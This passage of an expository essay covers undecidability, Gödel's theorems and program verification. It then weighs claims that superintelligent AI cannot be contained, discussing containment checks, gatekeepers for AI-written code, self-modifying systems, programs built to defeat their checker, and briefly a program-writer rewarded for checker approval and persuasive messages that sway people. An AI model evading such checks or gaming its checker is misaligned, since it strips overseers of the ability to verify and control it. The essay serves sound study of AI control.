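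Knowing that every program we will meet always answers makes some questions decidable, but not all. To find out whether such a program returns 5 on input 0, we can run it on 0 and wait. But consider a program that, on input n, runs M on w for n steps, then returns 1 if M has halted and 0 if it hasn't. This program always answers, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when M never halts on w. So no procedure decides "always returns 0", even for programs that are certain to answer. Rice also proved that no non-trivial property of the listed set is decidable for programs that always answer. He added that the same holds for the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts.

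### Questions outside Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text or to its running time, because programs with different texts and speeds can compute the same function. It also does not apply to a yes-or-no question about a single program. Such a question is always decidable, because either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Nobody knows which is correct for the Goldbach program, but decidability only requires that one of them is.

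The same is true of any finite collection of programs. Pérez-Acle notes that for each length k there is a finite table that gives the correct verdict on every program of length k or less. But no algorithm can produce the correct table for every k, because such an algorithm would let us look up the verdict on any program.

A fixed program can still give rise to an undecidable question if its input varies. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so deciding which inputs make it halt is the same problem as the halting problem for all programs. Hamkins and Nenu observe that Davis defined a separate halting problem for each machine, and that for a universal machine it is equivalent to the general one. The engineer, by contrast, wants to know whether any series of signals will ever make her controller power the motor with a door unlocked. That question has a single yes-or-no answer, and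 no undecidability theorem prevents her from finding it. After giving a plain reading of his theorem, Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Gödel's two theorems

Even if no algorithm settles every question about programs, the engineer may still hope to prove what she needs about her own. Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems concern what formal systems can prove. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves at least one of the two for every statement in its language.

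The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the first theorem for any consistent formal system F that contains Robinson arithmetic, which consists of seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. The theorem says that there is a statement in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes. Gödel assumed something stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency was enough.

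The second theorem requires F to be consistent and to contain somewhat more arithmetic, including a limited form of proof by induction. Under these conditions, F does not prove Cons(F), the arithmetical statement that F contains no proof of 0 = 1. This is relevant to whether a proof system can be used to establish its own reliability.

These conditions exclude some useful systems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. Alfred Tarski proved the same for the elementary theory of the real numbers, and for Euclidean geometry. The requirement that F be a formal system also matters, because a system that took every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would be consistent and complete. But no machine could recognise its axioms, so nobody could check its proofs.

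Gödel proved the first theorem by constructing a statement G for which F proves

G ↔ "F contains no proof of G".

Suppose F proved G. A machine can check proofs, and F contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the check, so F would also prove that it contains a proof of G. By the equivalence, F would then refute G and so be inconsistent. Now suppose F refuted G. By the equivalence, F would prove that it contains a proof of G. If F is consistent, it contains no such proof, so it would have proved that a nonexistent proof exists. Gödel's stronger assumption excludes this case, and Rosser avoided the assumption by using a more complicated statement.

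The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns proof in a particular system. The theorem doesn't show that some truths can't be proved at all, though people often conclude this. Any statement that one system can't prove is provable in another, if only in one that adopts it as an axiom. The encyclopedia also warns against confusing two senses of "undecidable". Logicians apply the word to classes of questions, and also to a single statement that a given system neither proves nor refutes.

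### From every program to a particular one

The two senses are connected, and the connection yields a limit that does reach single programs. Let F be a sound formal system whose language can express "program p never halts", where the text of p already includes its input. Suppose that F proved every true statement of this form. Then the engineer could decide whether any given p halts by alternating between two tasks:

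- Run p for one more step.
- Take the next text in a list of all finite texts, and check whether it is a proof in F that p never halts.

If p halts, the first task eventually shows it. If p runs forever, then by our supposition F can prove this, and the second task eventually finds the proof. Since F is sound, she will never find a proof that p runs forever when it halts. She would therefore have decided the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is a particular program that runs forever although F cannot prove that it does. Since F is sound, it can't prove that the program halts either.

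This is a version of Gödel's first theorem for sound systems. It assumes more than Gödel needed, since a consistent system can prove false statements, but the proof is shorter. For every sound system, some program runs forever but the system can't prove that it does. No single program has this property for all sound systems, because if p runs forever, we can add "p never halts" to F as an axiom and the enlarged system is still sound, though adding the axiom gives us no reason to believe it. There will then be another program that never halts, and the enlarged system can't prove that it doesn't.

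Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. In the lift example, program q searches the proofs in F for a proof that q never opens the doors between floors, and opens them if it finds one. (Kleene proved that a program can be written with access to its own text.) If F contained such a proof, q would find it and open the doors, and F would have proved something false. F is sound, so there is no such proof. The program therefore searches forever and the doors stay shut, so it is safe, but F can't prove that it is.

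The program q is longer than the checker it defeats by a fixed amount of text. Pérez-Acle built versions of q for four simple checkers, one of which approved only programs containing no forbidden instruction. The checkers were between 64 and 409 characters long, and each q was between 938 and 949 characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers approved its own q, and no q performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

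Anyone who knows that F is sound also knows, by the argument above, that q is safe, but this conclusion is only as well supported as the belief that F is sound.

Programs with a more ordinary purpose than defeating a proof system can have the same feature. The equation x² + y² = 3 has no solutions in whole numbers, so a program that looks for one will run forever. The proof is easy in this case. But work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, completed in 1970, implies that for every sound formal system, some equation of this type has no whole-number solutions, although the system can't prove it. The equation uses only addition and multiplication, but may have many variables.

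This applies even to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), which is more than strong enough for ordinary mathematics. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with about 7,900 states that presumably runs forever, but if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the machine does.

An older example shows how people can prove in one formal system what they can't prove in another. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents in base 2 as well. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. In 1982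 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Goodstein's theorem can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers. A program that computes any of these sequences until it reaches 0 therefore always stops, but proving this for every starting number requires stronger axioms than Peano's.

### Which failures can evidence reveal?

The engineer's specification may contain several types of requirement, and evidence bears on them differently. Pérez-Acle considers three: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. For each, he asks whether a single procedure can confirm every violation and whether a single procedure can confirm every case of compliance.

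Anyone can confirm that a program performs the forbidden operation by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program. The program "run M on w, then perform the forbidden operation", where running M has no outside effect, is safe exactly when M never halts on w. A procedure that confirmed every safe program would therefore also confirm every case of M running forever, which no procedure can do.

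For secrecy, neither is confirmable. Let the secret be 0 or 1. The program keeps the secret if it publishes the same sequence of values in both cases. Two short programs establish the result:

- "Run M on w, then publish the secret." This keeps the secret exactly when M never halts on w, so compliance is not confirmable.
- "If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run M on w and then publish 0." This gives the secret away exactly when M never halts on w, because then one run publishes a value and the other publishes nothing. So violations are not confirmable either.

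The second result depends on an observer with no clock, who can't tell whether a silent program has stopped or is just slow. Pérez-Acle says his conclusions apply to this kind of observer and not to every definition of secrecy. If the observer could time each value exactly, any difference between the two runs would show up at a definite moment, so a violation could be confirmed.

The clockless case also appears in his simulations. He ran each of 2.2 million random programs under the two secrets and compared what it had published when its time ran out. With a limit of 4,096 steps, the test rejected 5,434 programs that did keep the secret. Each published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. More time would not have helped, because one run would always be ahead of the other.

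Neither compliance with the requirement to answer every request nor violation of it is confirmable, also by reduction from halting. One program, on receiving request number n, runs M on w for n steps and answers only if M has not halted by then. It answers every request exactly when M never halts on w, so compliance is not confirmable. A second program runs M on w before answering anything. It violates the requirement exactly when M never halts on w, so violations are not confirmable.

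Secrecy and answering every request are harder to decide than whether a program ever performs the forbidden operation. If the engineer had a device that correctly answered every halting question, which no program can do, she could decide whether a program ever performs that operation by checking whether a search for it halts. Pérez-Acle proves that she still could not decide either of the other two requirements. Hamkins and Nenu note that Turing's question of whether a machine prints infinitely many digits is also strictly harder than the halting problem.

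A general theorem explains these results. Rice's 1953 paper described a way to construct confirmable properties. A program generates a list of finite sets, and a set has the property if it contains every member of at least one of them. If another program lists the members of a set of numbers, we can confirm that the set has the property by waiting until all the members of one of the finite sets have appeared. Rice conjectured that every confirmable property of listed sets arises in this way. This was later proved and is now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem, partly after Norman Shapiro. It implies that a computed function has a confirmable property exactly when some finite part of the function, meaning a table of finitely many inputs and their answers, has that property.

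Pérez-Acle proves a parallel result for visible actions. A behavioural property is confirmable exactly when some program can generate a list of finite records for which the programs with the property are those whose behaviour begins with a record on the list. "The motor ran while a door was unlocked" is confirmable because a finite log can contain the event and nothing later can undo it, but "Answers every request" is not, since a finite log covers only finitely many requests.

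The rule "never runs the motor with a door unlocked" doesn't fit either. A controller that does nothing complies, and its log is always empty. If an empty log were enough to confirm compliance, we could confirm it for every controller, because every log starts out empty.

Rice's theorem follows from the same observation. If a behavioural property is decidable, then both having it and lacking it can be confirmed. The program that never does anything either has the property or lacks it, and an empty log must be enough to confirm which. The same result must then hold for every program, so either all programs have the property or none do, which makes it trivial.

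The engineer can write some requirements so that she can confirm compliance, as Pérez-Acle recommends. For example, the engineer might require the controller to report the state of every door lock at start-up, before it first powers the motor. A short log can permanently confirm that the controller did so. But a start-up report can't guarantee that the motor will stay off whenever a door is unlocked, which the passenger still needs.

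### Machines with finite memory

The theorems so far assume that programs can use unlimited memory, but real controllers can't. A machine with m bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, has at most 2^m states. If it receives no outside signals, it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps, and from then on it repeats itself. So if it hasn't done anything forbidden by then, it never will. A controller that receives signals may move from one state to any of several others, and a checker has to follow each possibility, but there are still at most 2^m states to visit. It is therefore decidable whether such a machine can reach a forbidden state.

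The four-rule controller tracks two facts, so m = 2 and there are only four states. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 × 10¹² states, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 18 minutes to check them all. With 64 bits it would need about 585 years. A small chip with two kilobytes of memory has 16,384 bits, so the number of possible states has more than 4,900 digits.

This method works only if the amount of memory is fixed. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether her program is safe on every machine with finite memory, however large. Any fault that can occur with unlimited memory can also occur with some finite amount, because the run that leads to it uses only finitely much. Her question is therefore the same as the original undecidable problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every logical formula that is true in all finite structures,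 and Gumbau Mezquita uses this more general result to make the same point.

Nobody would check a controller by visiting every state if a proof could do the work, as the four-rule example shows. But could a clever checker be quick and correct on every program? Pérez-Acle proves that it couldn't, by giving the program that does the opposite a time limit. Let D be a checker that takes a program and a limit T, and always answers correctly whether the program performs a forbidden operation within T steps. He constructs a program d_T that does the following:

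1. Run D on the text of d_T with the limit T.
2. If D answers "safe", perform the forbidden operation.
3. If D answers "unsafe", stop without doing anything.

If D answers well before T steps have passed, d_T has time to act on the answer, and D is wrong. Since D is always right, it must take so long that d_T can't act before the limit. Let t be the number of steps D takes on this program. If running D inside another program slows it down by no more than a constant factor, then for large T

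t ≥ T/c,

where c is a constant that depends on D. So a checker that is always right must spend about the whole time limit on at least one program, give or take a constant factor. In one of the simulations, the checker watched a program for half the limit and then gave its verdict. With a limit of 1,024 steps, the verdict came after 513 steps, and the program written to defeat it opened the safe at step 515.

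The text of d_T is short because its length grows only with the number of digits in T. A time of 2^m is enough to settle how any m-bit machine behaves when it runs without outside signals. If T is 2^m, the checker must take time roughly proportional to 2^m on a program whose length is at most proportional to m. Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker that is always right about programs using m bits of memory must itself use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the checker's length.

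These bounds concern the worst program for each checker and don't limit how long checking takes on average. They also apply only to a checker that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" every time. A checker that may answer "don't know" can finish in the time it takes to read the program's text. It can approve a program whose text contains no instruction to power the motor and no means of acquiring one, and answer "don't know" for any other.

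## The argument that these theorems rule out confidence

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that these theorems do rule out confidence, at least in very capable systems. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. If we combine their reasoning with later work in the same spirit, the argument runs as follows:

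1. Safe behaviour is a non-trivial behavioural property.
2. No algorithm decides such a property for every program.
3. A sufficiently general system is, or can run, any program.
4. If no algorithm decides a question for every program, nobody can know the answer for this one.

If the argument is sound, nobody can know whether a sufficiently general system is safe. That includes its makers, because the premises don't depend on who built the system. The claim about algorithms, which is Rice's theorem or Pérez-Acle's version of it for visible actions, is the only one of the four premises not in dispute.

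### The case for the argument

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a machine whose program, R, takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the result. They say that containing it requires a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and a second function that lets R run only when Harm returns "false". No algorithm can compute Harm for every program. A program that first runs some machine T, isolated from the world, and then performs a harmful operation does harm exactly when T halts, so an algorithm that computed Harm for every program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

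To extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add an assumption. They say that because R and the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate any program on any input, and R's language must contain at least one harmful operation. They also consider avoiding the problem by building only systems that engineers can verify, but answer that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They say we will want superintelligent machines for problems like epidemics and climate change, which don't allow such restrictions.

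The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader argument in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on evidence from several fields to claim that people can't fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments, which doesn't use Rice's theorem, is that if a person could predict every decision of a system more intelligent than she is, she could make the same decisions herself, and then the system would not be more intelligent. Another is that whatever checks a system could itself be faulty, so it needs checking too, and so on without end.

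The argument about prediction resembles the point about chess programs, whose programmers can't foresee every move. Even if the argument is right, it only rules out predicting every decision. The engineer didn't need to predict any of the lift's journeys to show that its motor never runs with the doors unlocked.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed several dozen results of this kind and noted how fully each had been proven. They counted the impossibility of containment and of verification as proven. They marked the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven but not rigorously, and questioned the definition of "superhuman". They accepted the proof of uncontrollability only "under degenerate conditions". They concluded that we cannot have 100 per cent guarantees of security because of the limits of deduction.

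Gumbau Mezquita reaches the most sweeping conclusion. He identifies general intelligence with the ability to express every computable function, and argues that no procedure for certifying such systems can be infallible (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) all at once. But an engineer can often give up completeness. If a checker never approves an unsafe controller and it approves hers, then her controller is safe, even if the checker rejects other safe ones.

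### Does Rice's theorem cover safety?

Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that, by Rice's theorem, any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) is undecidable. They gave "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. Fox (2024) objected in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem covers much less.

Fox distinguishes properties of functions from traits of machines. A property is a collection of computable functions, and a trait is a collection of machines. Many machines can compute the same function, so he writes [M] for the set of all machines that compute the same function as M. A trait T is semantic if, for every machine M,

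M ∈ T ⇒ [M] ⊆ T.

A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, so does every other machine that computes the same function. Fox calls all other traits syntactic, such as having exactly n states. Some machines have that trait and some don't, so it is non-trivial, but anyone can decide it by counting the states. Running time and memory use are also syntactic in his sense. He concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral is not necessarily impossible.

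He is right that Alfonseca and colleagues misstated the theorem. His semantic traits are behavioural properties, with "behaviour" limited to the answers that a machine gives, and Rice's theorem applies only to those. But calling a trait syntactic doesn't make it decidable. Suppose that the engineer wants to know whether a program always answers promptly, in a time that grows no faster than the square of its input. Given a machine M and an input w, consider this program, which receives a number n:

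1. Run M on w for n steps.
2. If M has halted by then, wait for 2ⁿ steps.
3. Answer 0.

The program always answers 0, so it computes the same function whatever M and w are. It always answers promptly if M never halts on w, but if M does halt, it is slow for every large enough n. An algorithm that could always recognise prompt programs would therefore solve the halting problem, even though promptness is a syntactic trait.

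Fox's objection doesn't refute the main theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues either. They proved it directly from the halting problem, and they treated "harm" as an operation the program carries out, not a feature of the function it computes. They used Rice's theorem only afterwards, to argue that we might not be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

Another weakness of the premise is that "safe behaviour" may not pick out a definite collection of programs. Fox quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we don't realise how vague everything is until we try to make it precise. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm comes from one labelled instruction, whereas a real lift's command to open its doors is harmless at a landing but may be fatal between floors. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for this by including the state of the world in the input, but no engineer could write that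 input down.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply if nobody can say exactly which behaviour is safe, but then the engineer has nothing exact to prove either. She can replace "safe" with a narrower requirement, such as the rule about the motor and the doors. The premise is true for requirements like that, and the rest of the argument has to be answered in some other way.

### Systems that can run any program

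Many press reports took the paper on superintelligence to show that nobody could design complex AI without unintended consequences. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs. The reply argues that engineers could build one that doesn't, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. It adds that a machine that ran arbitrary programs all the time would hardly count as intelligent.

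Alfonseca and colleagues cite Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. CSER also uses this remark against their paper, pointing out that people can therefore run any program too, yet we don't call them unpredictable in principle, since they choose what to work on for reasons.

We can go further than CSER did, because a system that runs arbitrary programs can still be safe. The premise that a general system "is, or can run, any program" combines two different claims. A system that can run any program is still one particular program, and its safety depends on what the programs inside it can reach.

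If the programs can reach the harmful operation, the system is unsafe, and no theorem is needed to show it, since anyone can give the system a program that performs the operation. It remains undecidable which inputs do this, but the engineer already knows enough not to install the system. The programs might instead be unable to reach the operation. For example, a lift could have a screen on which passengers can play any game they load, with no way for the games to send commands to the motor or the doors. No algorithm can tell, for every game, whether it ever ends, but the motor still never runs with the doors unlocked, for the same reason as before. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this kind of separation themselves when they assume in their proof that machine T can't harm anyone while it runs.

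Separation is harder when people read the system's output. A game can't move the lift, but a persuasive enough message on the screen might get a passenger to force the doors. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that any communication with a contained superintelligence might be risky, and mention a proposal to let it answer only "yes" or "no". For a system that only gives people advice, there may be no single operation to block. This is a serious difficulty, but it comes from how people respond to messages and has nothing to do with computability.

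The definition of containment matters too. For Alfonseca and colleagues, a control strategy has to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act at all other times. A strategy that sometimes stopped a harmless action would fail their definition, although it might protect everyone. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper with this extra freedom. Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the smaller set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a set A for which

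O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

and for which an algorithm can decide membership. Such a set can exist even when no algorithm decides P. If the obligatory programs all have a simple, recognisable form, for example, the gatekeeper can admit programs of that form and no others.

This caution can exclude many safe systems, as Pérez-Acle found when he tested one very crude rule. He listed every possible system of a certain type with three, four or five states, and admitted only those in which the forbidden operation didn't appear at all. He admitted no unsafe systems this way, but the share of safe systems he admitted fell as the systems grew, from 71.9 per cent of those with three states to 47.3 per cent of those with five.

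CSER's suggestion that engineers build systems that don't run arbitrary programs is sound, but AI developers don't always follow it. Pérez-Acle's paper starts from an AI assistant that writes small programs and submits them to a gatekeeper, and he notes that language models with access to tools already submit code in this way. It is realistic to assume that these systems can run almost anything, and their safety depends heavily on what the code can access. Designers can also restrict the programming language. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the general question is undecidable but argue that people can still build provably aligned systems from proven operations.

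### From every program to this one

The last premise moves from all programs to one. In symbols, the theorem says

¬∃A ∀p (A answers correctly about p),

where A ranges over algorithms and p over programs. No single algorithm is right about every program. The sceptic needs a claim about the particular program in the machine room, and the theorem doesn't supply one. CSER makes the point with an analogy from mathematics. No procedure can take any mathematical statement and either prove or refute it, but this doesn't stop us from proving Pythagoras' theorem. CSER's own example of a predictable program prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

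Alfonseca and colleagues partly accept this. They note in their glossary that we can still predict whether some programs halt despite the halting problem, and they correctly interpret their main corollary to mean that no single algorithm solves the containment problem for every instance. But the paper's title, that superintelligence cannot be contained, is a claim about particular machines that the corollary doesn't support.

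They also say that, at best, we will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This holds for a checker that must give a verdict on every program, because it will be wrong about at least one. A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid errors entirely. Brcic and Yampolskiy's remark about 100 per cent guarantees needs the same qualification. The four-rule controller's commands are completely guaranteed to obey the door rule, provided the machine carries out its instructions correctly.

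CSER slightly overstates how rare the hard cases are. It says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but the Goldbach program needs only four steps. An engineer also doesn't gain knowledge of her program just by learning that such knowledge is possible. CSER does warn that real AI systems may be so complex that nobody can predict them in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

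A sceptic can also fall back on the more defensible claim that the engineer's controller may be safe even though a given formal system can't prove it. Pérez-Acle shows that for every sound formal system there are infinitely many such programs.

If an engineer has proved in a sound formal system that her controller behaves as intended, then it is not one of the exceptional programs whose good behaviour that system cannot prove. Gödel's theorem lets a sceptic choose such a program after seeing the formal system, but the engineer writes the controller, and she can write it so that a proof exists. If she has no proof, the sceptic may be right that her controller is an exception, but the theorem gives no sign that it is. Her reason for doubt is the missing proof, and she would have that reason without the theorem.

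The exceptions are also all safe. If a program ever opens the lift doors between floors, it does so after finitely many steps, and a formal system with enough arithmetic to reproduce those steps can prove that it does. So if such a formal system can neither prove nor refute that the doors stay shut between floors, they do stay shut. After this retreat, the sceptic can claim only that a program might be safe without our being able to establish it, which is a limit on our knowledge and not evidence of danger.

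Gumbau Mezquita has a different argument about particular systems, based on testing. He considers schemes that check a system's behaviour on a finite list of inputs and approve the system if it behaves correctly on all of them. For every such scheme, he describes a system that passes but behaves incorrectly on every input not on the list. Even if the scheme adds inputs at each stage, the list is always finite, so a new version of the system can still pass.

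This is right about testers who see only behaviour. But Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour and will therefore miss some violations. The engineer is a counterexample. She read four rules, and her argument covered every series of signals the lift could receive. Someone who has the design can sometimes settle infinitely many cases with a short argument, which nobody can do by watching the lift.

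### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. Given enough time, an exhaustive search of a finite machine's states would do this. This concession refutes the premise that if no algorithm can decide a question for every program, nobody can know the answer for a particular program. He thinks the main difficulty arises when a system rewrites itself.

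He represents self-modification by a rule Φ, which turns the text x of a program into the text Φ(x) of its next version. The rule must treat programs alike if they compute the same function. He then asks for which programs an update leaves the verdict on some property P unchanged. If φₓ is the function that program x computes, these are the programs in the set

{x : φₓ ∈ P ⇔ φ_Φ(x) ∈ P}.

He proves that no algorithm decides membership of this set, given two conditions. A program that never answers must lack P both before and after the update, and at least one program must have P before the update and lose it afterwards. Since Φ treats programs alike if they compute the same function, "the update leaves the verdict unchanged" is a property of computed functions. The program that never answers has this property and the program that loses P does not, so the property is non-trivial and, by Rice's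 theorem, undecidable.

The conditions exclude the engineer's rule about the motor and the doors, because a controller that never does anything satisfies it, but the result still extends to rules of this kind. Suppose an update adds the instruction "if the program ever sounds the chime, open the doors between floors". Consider the program "run M on w with no outside effect, then sound the chime". Before the update, every program of this form keeps the doors shut between floors. After the update, such a program keeps them shut exactly when M never halts on w. So no algorithm can determine, for every safe program, whether this update will leave it safe.

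Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion, that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever". In his view, we can certify that a property will last only if the system eventually stops changing its behaviour. That doesn't follow from his theorem. Let P be the property of answering every input, and consider an update rule that first finds the program's answer to the input 0:

- If the answer is 0, the new version answers 0 to that input and never answers any other.
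- If the answer is some other number, the new version adds 1 to every answer that the old one gave.

A program that never answers will still never answer after the update, because the search for its answer to 0 never ends. A program that always answers 0 loses the property. Both of his conditions therefore hold, so no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the update leaves the verdict unchanged. But if we start with a program that always answers 1, the next version always answers 2, the one after that always answers 3, and so on. The behaviour keeps changing, yet every version clearly answers every input. In fact, if we already know that a program answers every input, we can find out whether its next version will too by running the current one on 0.

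Engineers can use the same idea deliberately. If updates to a lift controller can change only how long the doors wait, the argument from the four rules covers every future version, because it doesn't depend on waiting times. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply to a system limited to a fixed set of permitted changes, but adds that the system loses some capacity to improve itself. How much it loses depends on what the improvements are for. A lift that learns when people arrive for work can become much better at its job without any change to the door rules.

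If the engineer can't restrict the updates in advance, she can check each version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system which starts using its new version straight away will act for a while without a certificate, since checking takes time. A system that waits for the check to finish avoids this but is out of service until then. That is tolerable for a lift that updates itself at night, but less so for a system that rewrites itself every few seconds. He says his results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a given one ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

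### Random programs and hostile ones

The theorems establish that hard cases exist but not how often people will meet them. Pérez-Acle tried to find out by generating 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. A program could do simple operations on a few stored numbers, jump from one line to another, publish a number, or perform a forbidden operation. About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. He then tested how well a short trial run would catch these, approving any program that did nothing forbidden during the run.

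A run of 8 steps caught every unsafe program among the shortest ones, but the test did worse as programs grew longer. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, it wrongly approved 30.2 per cent after 8 steps, 2.9 per cent after 16 and 0.2 per cent after 32. It missed two programs after 64 steps and none after 128. At every length, the median unsafe program reached its first violation between steps 2 and 6, and the slowest in the collection took 123 steps.

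Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 valid programs with up to four instructions in a slightly smaller language. Every unsafe program performed the forbidden operation by step 6. Methods that classified a program as safe or unsafe only on conclusive evidence were able to classify 98.2 per cent of the programs, with no errors.

These results are good evidence that undecidability rarely causes trouble for programs picked at random, but Pérez-Acle's error counts exclude the programs whose true status he couldn't establish. If some of those would perform the forbidden operation after a very long time, the test missed them and the counts omit those errors.

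The results are weak evidence about programs that people design. Pérez-Acle says they don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave, and that a different way of choosing programs would give different rates. His safety test ran each program once, on a single input, whereas a lift controller responds to signals for decades and may fail only after an unusual series of them. Engineers also test their programs and fix the faults they find. A team that ran every program for 128 steps would have caught every unsafe program in Pérez-Acle's count, so any faults left in a well-tested controller are likely to appear late or rarely.

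A program with a purpose can easily run for longer before its first violation than the random ones did. Pérez-Acle wrote one that goes through the square numbers and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is a million or more. The trial run caught it at step 1,001. He also ran the Goldbach program for a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and passed the test. Both programs search for something that is a long way off or may not exist, and neither is meant to deceive anyone.

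Checkers do far worse on programs written to defeat them. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on such programs, with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time, and the other seven were always wrong. Two of those seven ran the program for only part of the limit, one searched its text for the forbidden operation, and one judged it by its length. Of the remaining three, one approved everything, one rejected everything, and one chose at random.

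An engineer who wants her lift to be safe has no reason to write a controller that consults its own checker and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A saboteur might write one, and so might an automatic program-writer that is rewarded whenever the checker approves. You can't always tell from a program's text which of these produced it, but a record of who built it and why may help.

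## Writing a program together with its proof

Anyone who has to judge whatever programs they are given will eventually get one that their methods can't handle. The lift engineer has an easier task because she chooses which controller to install, and can choose one whose proof she knows how to write.

Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra turned this idea into a way of programming. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave rules for proving what a program does from its text. In his lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra argued that writing a program first and looking for a proof afterwards only adds to the programmer's work. He wanted the programmer to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand", and to consider only programs simple enough for that. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns methods that must work for all programs, and Dijkstra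 wanted a proof only for the program being written.

### Dividing 17 by 5

Hoare's rules concern statements that link a program to what is true before and after it runs. In today's notation,

{P} C {Q}

means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example, if r is 17 before a program subtracts 5 from it, r is 12 afterwards. Programmers now call such a statement a Hoare triple.

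One of Hoare's own examples was division by repeated subtraction. Let x be a whole number that is 0 or more, and let y be a positive whole number. The engineer wants a quotient q and a remainder r for which

x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y.

She can work out the program from this goal. The first two conditions are easy to satisfy, by setting q to 0 and r to x. The condition r < y may still fail, so she needs a step that makes r smaller without spoiling the other two. Subtracting y from r lowers q·y + r by y, and adding 1 to q raises it by y again. The subtraction leaves r at 0 or above as long as r was at least y beforehand. That gives her the whole program:

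1. Set q to 0 and r to x.
2. While r ≥ y, subtract y from r and add 1 to q.

With x = 17 and y = 5, it runs like this:

| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r | Is r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no |

The value of q·5 + r never changes. The statement "x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0" is an invariant of the loop, which means that it is true when the loop starts and every pass leaves it true. A line of algebra shows this for all numbers at once. After a pass, the new quotient is q + 1 and the new remainder is r − y, and

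(q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + r = x.

The loop stops only when r < y, and then all three conditions hold. The argument from the lift's four rules has the same form, and its invariant is "the motor is off or the doors are locked".

Suppose she had carelessly written "while r > y". The program would still divide 17 by 5 correctly, so a test with those numbers would not reveal the mistake. But the program would report that 15 divided by 5 is 2 with remainder 5. She would find the mistake while writing the proof, without thinking to try 15, because a loop that runs while r > y ends with r ≤ y, and she needs r < y.

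### Why the loop stops

The invariant shows that the answer is right if the loop stops, but Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that it does stop. If y is 0, r stays at 17 while q rises forever. The invariant remains true, since 17 = q·0 + 17, but the loop never ends because r never falls below y. If y is −5, each subtraction makes r larger, from 17 to 22 to 27 and so on. The invariant still holds, since 17 = 1·(−5) + 22 after the first subtraction, and again the loop never ends.

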